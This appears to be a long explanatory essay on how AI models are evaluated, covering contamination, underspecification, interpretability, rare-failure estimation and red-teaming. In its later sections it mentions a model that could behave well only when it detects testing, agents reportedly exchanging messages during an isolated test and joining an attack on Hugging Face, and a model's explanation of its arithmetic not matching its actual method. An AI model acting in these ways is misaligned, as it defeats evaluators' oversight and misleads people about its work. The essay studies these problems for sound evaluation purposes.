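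Members of the team told The Decoder that the episode showed the value of openness, because outsiders could not have found the fault without the published data. That is a fair point, and similar mistakes in closed models would probably go unnoticed. The team members also cited the company Ellamind's evaluation on withheld questions, which confirmed the results. Withheld questions are the right kind of evidence, but the evaluation was not independent because Ellamind belongs to the consortium.

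In the report's own comparisons, Soofi S beat Olmo 3 32B by 10.8 points on HumanEval and 7.4 on MBPP, which are both old and widely copied. It was 1.1 points behind on LBPP, a newer set designed with contamination in mind. LBPP's problems may require different skills, but it would have been overconfident to count HumanEval and MBPP as two separate confirmations of a lead in programming.

### When breadth is enough

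For some purposes a representative test makes it unnecessary to know how a model gets its answers. Suppose a company wants a model to sort customers' emails into 30 categories. Its staff label 2,000 emails chosen at random from last month's, none of which were ever public. The model sorts 94 per cent of them correctly, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the company should expect between 500 and 700 mistakes in the next 10,000 emails.

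The model may recognise many of these emails because they resemble examples in its training data. The estimate is still valid, since next month's emails will resemble those examples just as often. The stored share *s* in the formula for the score is the same in use as in the test, so we don't need to separate it from *g*. The test has to cover only what customers write about, in the proportions in which they write about it, so it doesn't have to include law or chemistry. A random sample of their emails meets both requirements.

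The estimate is useful to the company because any misfiled email wastes only a few minutes of someone's time. If one kind of mistake could do more harm than all the others together, the average would be the wrong figure to use, and a sample of 2,000 emails might not contain a single example of that mistake. The estimate also remains useful only while the emails stay much the same. When the company launches a new product or starts selling in another country, customers will write about other things, and the company will need a new sample.

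## What does evidence about how answers are produced add?

A company that uses a model to sort emails needs a new test sample whenever its customers start writing about a new topic. If it knew how the model works, it might predict which of the new emails the model would misfile. It can't predict this from a score alone, because models with equal scores may use different methods and so make different mistakes when the topics change.

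### Fifty models with the same score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same image-recognition network 50 times on the ImageNet photographs. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. They tested all 50 models on held-out photographs and on distorted copies of them.

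| Photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

With a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated photographs, the best of 50 models would typically score about 11 points above the worst. On ordinary photographs, the gap would be about half a point. Random errors can't explain the larger gap, since on a test of 50,000 photographs they would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. Scores on ordinary photographs also did little to predict which models would do best on distorted ones.

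D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The data don't determine which method such a model learns, so the method may depend on the random seed. Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data that misleads every model in the same way. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and a model can learn to diagnose cancer from the ink. Changing the seed wouldn't fix that, because the ink predicts the diagnosis in the training photographs.

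The researchers also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The models performed similarly on held-out images. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data, and two models that were equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras differed in calibration on the new one. With only ten models and 287 images from the new camera, the experiment can't show how large such differences usually are. But a clinic could not have used held-out scores to tell which of these models was best for the new camera.

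### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model can also give almost perfect answers without learning the structure that makes them right. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, one for each street along the way. The models learned to predict the next item in the list and never saw the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

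The researchers made three sets of training routes: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and 91 million random walks through the streets. They then asked the models for directions between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the models' routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time.

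Two common checks also suggested that the models had learned the map. The next turn they gave was legal almost every time. A probe, a simple program trained to read information from a network's internal activity, identified the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases.

Legal moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the state of the board. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect 4 that continues until the board is full. If the board has seven columns with 1,000 spaces each, a player who picks columns at random without looking makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

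A stricter test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The same onward routes are possible in both cases, so a model that knows the map should accept the same continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three models scored between 0.05 and 0.50.

The researchers also reconstructed a street map from 6,400 routes generated by the model trained on random walks. Some streets ran in impossible directions, and others would need flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors couldn't explain the flaws in the model's map.

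Finally, the researchers forced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | Same-place score | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
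| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged just under 40 turns. If the test routes were about as long, about 68 per cent of trips would have had no detour at the 1 per cent rate. The first model completed 69 per cent, so a single detour was apparently enough to make a trip fail in most cases.

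The maps drawn from all three models' routes were incoherent, but the model trained on random walks handled detours far better. A model with an incoherent map therefore isn't always fragile. Random walks include many odd turns, so this model's training data may have resembled detours. The model also had about 31 times as many training routes as the first model and a network 17 times as large, so the experiment can't show which difference helped most.

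The exact figures apply only to these networks. A follow-up, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), found that networks of about the same size did substantially better with 48 layers than with 12. It also changed the test so that failures were more likely to come from a faulty map than from difficulty planning long routes.

Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in general language models when they gave eight of them puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored only 0.21 for consistency, and the highest score among the eight models was 0.53, by Qwen 1.5 110B.

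### Facts and procedures in the training data

All these differences showed up in the models' answers once the researchers asked the right questions. The training data can provide further evidence. When a model recalls a fact, its answer should depend heavily on the texts that state the fact, whereas no single text should matter as much when it applies a general method.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, looked for such a pattern in Pythia, a family of models whose training data is open to search. They paired a phrase *x* from each question with a related phrase *y* from the correct answer, then counted how often the two occurred in the same document:

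$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{number of documents containing both } x \text{ and } y}{\text{number of documents containing } x}$$

For example, if 1,000 documents mention the capital of Australia and 600 of those also mention Canberra, the result is 0.6. The researchers ranked the pairs twice, once by this figure and once by the probability the model gave the answer phrase, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

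On TriviaQA, the rank correlation exceeded 0.35 on the strongest measure and tended to be higher in larger models. On MMLU questions that mainly need knowledge, it exceeded 0.25 but fell as models grew. The correlation was not significant for translation or for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Wang and colleagues concluded that models rely more on memorisation for facts and more on generalisation for translation and reasoning.

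The result for mathematics is weak evidence because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the GSM8K problems, and models that can't solve the problems might show no correlation for that reason alone. The evidence on translation is stronger because the larger models translated better and produced more phrase pairs that were absent from the training data.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied models that could do the mathematics. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. Retraining without each document, as counterfactual memorisation requires, would cost far too much. An influence function instead estimates how giving a document slightly more weight in training would change the model's parameters, and how that would change the log-probability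 *f* of the answer:

$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and *L* for the model's loss on document *x*. The gradient ∇*L* shows how this loss changes with each parameter, and *H* describes how sharply the overall training loss curves. A positive result means the document made the answer more probable.

Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked five million training documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions required doing a short calculation such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line or solving a simple equation.

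For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. Missing answers don't fully explain the low figures for reasoning, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found at least one step of the solution in less influential documents in the sample.

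Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with slope questions with different numbers. Many gave the formula or a short program for calculating a slope. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. This is good evidence that the models had learned a procedure. But documents that helped with one type of problem mostly didn't help with the others, so the evidence is stronger for generalisation to new numbers than to new kinds of mathematics.

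The sample was a small part of the training data, so it could have missed a rare document with the exact solution. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, since the sample contained many relevant answers that had little influence. They also left out the fine-tuning data, which often contains worked solutions.

Tracing answers in this way requires the training data and the model's parameters, so outsiders can't do it for most commercial models. Tracing one answer by ranking all the pretraining data would also take about as much computation as the pretraining itself.

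### From storing sums to calculating them

Researchers can also examine the network to see which calculation it performs. The clearest results come from tiny models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the general procedure a small network learned for modular addition after it had memorised its examples. In this arithmetic, totals wrap around to 0 after 112. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 − 113 = 13.

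Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

By then, the network was treating numbers as angles on a circle. It combined the angles for *a* and *b*, then gave each possible answer *c* a score based on

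$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

This is 1, its highest value, when *c* is the right answer. The network added up the results for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), because with only one value a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. For 55 + 71, the wrong answer 21 gets 0.998 when *k* is 14 but −0.99 when *k* is 35, so the right answer, 13, has a clearly higher total.

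The researchers tested this account by removing the parts of the calculation that used these five values, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Removing everything at the other values slightly improved performance. They also tracked the method during training and found that it formed before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came as the network discarded its stored answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), interference from those answers had been holding the general method back.

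A held-out test would have shown that the finished network could generalise, but not that it was already learning to do so while its score was low. Examining the network also showed why its method works for every pair. But few tasks have such a simple structure, and this network was trained only on this one.

### How a commercial model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates its calculations using 30 million features, components that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features affected one another, then tested these findings by changing some of the features in the original model.

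For 36 + 59, one path through the network estimated the answer as near 92. Another used a memorised table of single-digit sums to get the last digit, which is 5 when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. Like the patterns that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models, this method combines stored facts with rules that apply to many sums.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that didn't mention addition, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume's year is 1959 plus 36, so the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This shows that the model used the same stored fact in a new setting, which a test of sums alone wouldn't have revealed.

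Such analysis still explains only a small part of what commercial models do. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model they used to study the original is imperfect, and it copies the original's attention patterns (which control how information moves between words) without explaining them. In its summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic acknowledged that it doesn't understand how models do most of what they do.

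Leading models are now much more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that methods for explaining models have lagged behind the models' abilities. It warns that the gap may widen as models grow, and that a partial or incorrect explanation could give people false confidence.

An explanation of how a model produced an answer can be correct but incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that the model first identified Texas and then the capital of Texas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But they also found a shortcut that led from Dallas to Austin without the intermediate step. Finding the two-step method therefore doesn't show that it alone produced this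 answer, or that the model would use it for every city.

### Written explanations

A model's explanation of how it got an answer can be wrong, although asking for one is much easier than examining the network. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as schools teach. They found a different method in the network. They suggest that the model learned to add through one process and learned to explain addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training data.

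In that example, the model had already answered when the researchers asked for an explanation. Reasoning models write their steps first and can use them to produce the answer, so the steps may matter more. They may still be incomplete or inaccurate, since the model may also rely on a remembered answer that it doesn't mention. A correct written solution to a famous problem is therefore weak evidence that the model worked it out.

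One way to check whether a model uses its written steps is to change a number in them and let the model continue. If the final answer changes accordingly, the model was using that step. If the model still gives the original answer, it may have recalled the answer or noticed the mistake, so researchers would need to repeat the test on unfamiliar problems.

### Testing a claim about a mechanism

Claims about what happens inside a network also have to be tested against its behaviour. In the taxi experiment, the test with two routes to the same place and the forced detours showed that the models lacked a good map, even though the probe found each model's location more than 90 per cent of the time. A probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it consistently.

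When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they also regard the effect on the model's output as the most important check, because effects on other features can be an artefact of the method.

Even if behaviour settles the matter, examining the network can help researchers choose which questions to ask, since there are far too many to try them all. Suppose a model adds by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 would lead to the correct answer, 95, because that is the nearest number ending in 5. An estimate of 88 would lead to 85. Many of the model's mistakes should therefore be wrong by exactly ten. A researcher could check this by collecting a few hundred wrong answers, without examining the network again. If the errors had no such pattern, the explanation would be wrong or would cover only some sums.

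### Which decisions does this evidence affect?

Evidence about how a model produces answers is most useful when the model will face cases that differ from the test in a way that affects its method. A company that plans to use the first taxi model during roadworks should expect it to fail, even though 99 per cent of its ordinary routes are valid. Someone who tests a model on well-known facts but needs it for obscure ones should expect lower accuracy if its answers depend on how often each fact appears in the training data.

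If the new cases are available, testing models on them directly is usually better than studying how the models produce answers. A hospital about to change its cameras can learn more from a few hundred images taken with the new camera than from a partial account of how each model processes images. If the camera hasn't arrived, evidence about how the models work may be all the hospital has, and even a well-supported mechanism gives it only a hypothesis to check later.

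The method matters little for other decisions, such as whether to keep using the email sorter while the emails stay the same. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), networks that learn modular addition may use either of two algorithms, "Clock" or "Pizza". If a Clock network and a Pizza network both get every possible sum right, anyone who needs only the answers can use either. Someone who agrees with Block that intelligence depends on internal processing might still want to know which algorithm each network uses.

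How a model produces its answers also matters less when a user can check each one. If a computer verifies every step of a mathematical proof, the proof is valid whether the model discovered it or copied it from an old paper. Its origin matters only for predicting whether the model can prove the next theorem.

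## Why can rare and extreme cases be missing from a realistic test set, and what can be done?

The company that tested its email sorter on 2,000 random emails knows roughly how many emails the model will misfile. Suppose one email in 100,000 reports that a product has caught fire. The sample probably includes no such email, so the company has no evidence about how the model would handle one.

### How large must a test be to include a rare case?

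If a kind of case makes up a share *p* of the test distribution, a randomly drawn question is something else with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* questions in a test are something else is therefore

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a type of case makes up one in 100,000 questions, a randomly sampled test of 10,000 questions has about a 90.5 per cent chance of not including it at all. A test needs about 300,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. Even then, one example shows very little about how reliably the model handles cases of that kind. Collecting 100 examples by random sampling would take about ten million questions.

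The same formula shows how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a model gets through *n* random questions without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is again (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. If the failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than one in 20 tests of *n* cases would show no failures, so 3/*n* is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

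After 1,000 clean results, the bound is 0.3 per cent, so the test can't rule out three million failures in a billion uses, though the true figure may be much lower or even zero. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that, at this volume, behaviour with a probability of one in a million could occur thousands of times a day. A developer would need about three million clean random tests to lower the bound to one in a million.

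### Estimating what the sample left out

A sample also contains some information about the cases that are missing from it. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out how to use it while breaking codes in the Second World War. Their estimate of the probability that the next case will be of a kind not yet seen is

$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{n}$$

Suppose the company's staff sort their 2,000 emails into detailed kinds of request and find 60 kinds that occur only once. The estimate is then that 60/2,000, or 3 per cent, of future emails will be of a kind that isn't in the sample.

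This works because if any of the 60 emails had arrived last, it would have been of a kind not found among the other 1,999. Each of the 2,000 emails was equally likely to arrive last, so there was a 60 in 2,000 chance that the last one would be of a new kind. In the example from Feldman's long-tail argument, about 17 per cent of the examples were the only one from their subgroup, so about 17 per cent of new cases would come from subgroups with no examples.

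The estimate gives only the missing kinds' combined share of emails. A figure of 3 per cent could mean 30 missing kinds that each make up one email in 1,000, or 3,000 kinds that each make up one in 100,000. The estimate also depends on how finely the staff divide the emails into kinds, and it doesn't show which missing kinds are dangerous. The reports of fires would add only 0.001 percentage points to it.

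### Driverless cars and critical software

In the 2016 report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Human drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, which the driverless cars would have to cover without a single death. That would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. At the time of the report, no developer's cars had driven more than about 1.3 million miles.

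The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone before they sell the cars.

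Engineers faced this problem earlier with software. For a computer whose failure could crash an aircraft, a typical target is no more than one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 340 years for a thousand running at once. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that such targets are often at or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate, even if the software meets them.

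Past success supports only modest forecasts. Suppose someone initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then sees a system run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so after 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only one in two. Better forecasts have to draw on other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

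These calculations also assume that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Strigini makes this point about cars in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Developers replace language models every few months, and users keep finding new things to ask, so a long record without failures for one model is only indirect evidence about its successor.

### Why a more realistic test doesn't help

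Test makers often try to improve a benchmark by making it more like real use. This gives a better estimate of average performance, but rare cases will then be as rare in the test as they are in real use. If one real request in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any dangerous requests. Similarly, a driving test that copied ordinary traffic would almost never include a child running into the road, so an examiner who wants to see how a learner reacts has to make the test less realistic.

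This matters most when the rare case does far more harm than the common ones. Suppose a bank is choosing between two models. An ordinary mistake costs the bank £1 in staff time. One request in 100,000 is part of an elaborate fraud, and approving it costs the bank £1 million. Model A always approves these requests and Model B never does.

| Per million requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 50,000 | 60,000 |
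| Approved frauds | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| Expected cost | £10.05 million | £0.06 million |

Model A is one percentage point more accurate, but its mistakes cost 167 times as much. The ten frauds account for more than 99 per cent of that cost and lower its accuracy by only 0.001 points. On a test of 10,000 real requests, Model A would very probably come first, and nine times out of ten the test would contain no frauds. One fraud would lower Model A's score by only 0.01 points. To measure the difference in cost, the bank would have to weight each mistake by its cost and make sure the test included some frauds.

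### Cases missing for other reasons

Some cases would be missing from a test of any size, because a benchmark needs a right answer to each question and its makers tend to drop questions on which people disagree. The GSM1k team, for example, discarded problems on which its solvers gave different answers. This is sensible for school arithmetic, but in medicine the same rule would remove the scans that specialists find hardest to interpret, which are often the ones hospitals most want help with.

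Test makers also clean their data, and may delete messages that are very short, garbled, full of spelling mistakes or written in two languages. Most of these are worthless, but someone writing in an emergency may produce this kind of message. The cleaned test would then overstate how well the model handles emergencies, even if the original sample was representative.

Other cases are missing because they haven't happened yet. A collection of past emails can't include complaints about next year's product or a type of fraud that nobody has invented. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones.

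Some events are too dangerous to stage in a test. For example, nobody would cause a blackout to see how a model controlling part of an electricity network responds. A simulation is safer, but it includes only the faults and side effects that its makers thought to program.

Finally, some failures arise only when systems interact. Suppose one shop's software always sets its price 1 per cent below a rival's, and the rival's software always charges 25 per cent more than the first shop. Each rule works well against a shop with steady prices, but together they raise the price by about 24 per cent every round, to ten times its original level after 11 rounds. Testing either program alone wouldn't reveal this. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged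 messages during a test in July and joined in an attack on Hugging Face.

A test can also miss a case because the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses the possibility that a model will look for clues about whether it is in training or in real use, and behave well only in training. If a model reacted to signs of testing in the same way, the formula 3/*n* would not apply, because the model's behaviour on the test questions wouldn't be a sample of its behaviour in use, and adding more questions with the same signs wouldn't help.

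### Including more of the rare cases

The simplest remedy is to put more rare cases in the test than chance would supply, then correct for this in the overall score. Suppose that one email in 10,000 reports a dangerous fault. The company's staff collect 1,000 of these reports and 1,000 ordinary emails. The model misfiles 5 per cent of the reports and 6 per cent of the ordinary emails. Weighting each result by its share of real emails gives the overall error rate:

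$$0.0001 \times 0.05 + 0.9999 \times 0.06 \approx 0.06$$

The overall rate is almost the same as for ordinary emails alone, but the company has also learned that the model will misfile about five fault reports in every million emails. A random sample of 2,000 emails would have only an 18 per cent chance of containing any fault reports.

To do this, the staff must find the rare cases. If they search old emails for the word "fire", they will miss the customer who wrote that the kettle "went up", and the model may miss that email for the same reason. They also need to know how common fault reports are. If the true share is one in 1,000, the model will misfile 50 reports per million emails rather than five. The method measures performance on ordinary emails less precisely, since half the test goes to the rare ones, and it still misses kinds of case that nobody has thought of.

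### Searching for failures

Developers also use people or other models to look for inputs that make a model fail, which is known as red-teaming. An automatic search might change a few words of a request, keep the changes that bring the model closer to failing, and repeat this thousands of times. It can reveal failures that random sampling would almost never find. The forced detours in the taxi experiment similarly tested the models in situations that were rare in two of the three sets of training routes.

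A search doesn't show how often a failure would occur in use. If it succeeds on the 50,000th attempt, one in 50,000 is not an estimate of the failure rate, because the program chose each attempt based on earlier ones. For the same reason, a search that finds nothing doesn't provide an upper bound on the failure rate like 3/*n*. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice. It can also miss failures by changing the wrong part of the input or by settling on a poor solution.

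Developers should fix some faults however rarely they have occurred. If a certain wording makes a model reveal other customers' details, and someone publishes it, people will start using it deliberately. The usual fix is adversarial training, which adds the inputs found by the search to the training data. But Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives only weak protection against others.

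### Turning a search into an estimate

Importance sampling recovers some of the lost information about frequency. Researchers draw inputs from an altered distribution *q*, in which failures are common, and correct for the alteration. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in the original distribution and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered one, the true failure rate is the average over the altered distribution of

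$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model fails on } x\\ 0 & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Suppose every failing input is 10,000 times as likely in the altered distribution as in the original. Each failure found in the altered distribution then counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. If 200 out of 1,000 samples fail, the estimated failure rate in the original distribution is 0.2/10,000, or one in 50,000. Drawing 1,000 samples from the original distribution would probably have found no failures.

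Wu and Hilton tested the method on models with one, two and four layers. They gave the models short strings of randomly chosen tokens, such as pieces of code or Spanish words, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. To establish the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. For each distribution, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs of the model.

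Two kinds of importance sampling did better than ordinary sampling. The first made each input token more likely if, on average, it raised the model's score for the target. The second took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could also find tokens that raised the score only in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

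Both methods depend on finding at least some inputs that cause the failure. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, however common the failure is. The experiments were also far from ordinary use, because the input tokens were independent of one another and the behaviour studied was the output of a single token. A developer worried about one particular token could block it.

### Rare answers to the same request

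A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a request that usually gets a safe answer can occasionally get a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable next word, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

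Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities with fewer samples by using an altered version of each model that gave harmful answers more often, then reweighting the results. They report that this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's parameters. It also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful, so the estimate excludes any harm that the judge fails to detect.

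The researchers also reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the models. This often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from less than one in a million to about one in five. The higher figure is likely to be too high because it is the largest of 25 noisy estimates, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how a model responds when users ask for the same thing in their own words.

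### When the altered model fails differently

Reweighting works only if the altered version also produces the original model's failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the problem under-coverage. Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, each occurring in one answer out of 100,000, and the altered version produces the first kind in one answer out of ten but the second in only one out of ten million.

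In 1,000 samples, the researchers would see about 100 failures of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. Their estimate would be one in 100,000, half the true total, and they could not tell from the results that it was wrong. If a failure of the second kind did appear, it would have a weight of 100, because it is 100 times rarer in the altered version than in the original. That one answer would raise the estimate to about one in ten, 5,000 times the true total.

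Liu and colleagues draw all their samples from the original model rather than the altered version. They start many answers at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they sort the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drop some of the others, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

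Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and ten look promising. The program could make 500 copies from these ten. The ten had a combined weight of 1/100, so each copy gets 1/50,000. The program also cuts the other 990 answers to 500, which share the remaining 99/100. Half the effort now goes into the promising answers, but they still have only 1 per cent of the total weight in the estimate. A poor choice of groups wastes effort but doesn't make the estimate too high or too low on average.

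Liu and colleagues compared this method with two others, including that of Angell and colleagues, by estimating how often a small model would continue a children's story with toxic text. They report that the best version of their method was 1 per cent out on average over 40 runs, compared with 10.5 and 34.7 per cent for the others. These figures are weak evidence of which method is better, because the "true" probability used for comparison, about 1.24 in 100,000, was itself an estimate. It came from about a million samples, which contained only 13 toxic stories, so it could easily be wrong by a quarter or more.

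The standard deviation between runs is more informative. It was about 2 in 100,000 for the better versions of the new method and around 4 in 100,000 for the other two, compared with about 3 in 100,000 expected from ordinary sampling with the same number of samples. The better versions were therefore roughly twice as efficient as ordinary sampling in this test, while the other two were less efficient. Even so, a single run of the new method could easily be out by more than the probability it was estimating.

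The new method's advantage was much clearer when the definition of failure changed. Liu and colleagues first estimated how often a different story would become extremely toxic, then used the same samples to estimate how often it would be at least moderately toxic. The other two methods' estimates were about 60 per cent too low, because they had sampled mostly extreme stories and few moderate ones. The new method's estimates were off by between 1 and 14 per cent. This matters because developers often revise their definitions of harm.

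### Estimating failures without finding any

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. Their more successful method runs the model on ordinary inputs and records its internal activity just before it chooses a token. It splits each record into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model choose the target token.

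The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. If they don't, many of the artificial records will combine parts that could never occur together. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still think the approach is promising because searching for an input that produces a given output is sometimes hopeless. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that makes a good cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the function's outputs behave as if they were random.

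Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with the same models and distributions and found that the two search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had corrected for this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. Nobody would know these probabilities in practice, so the ranking of the methods may depend partly on the adjustment. The method that combines records avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

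Parulekar and Liu's own method divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a million can be reached in six steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the one before. The program starts with a large set of artificial activity records, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. It then estimates the event's probability by multiplying the shares of records that pass each step. The method relies on a formula for which patterns of activity are typical, and they traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit between this formula and the real activity.

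Which method is best depends on what a mistake would cost. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

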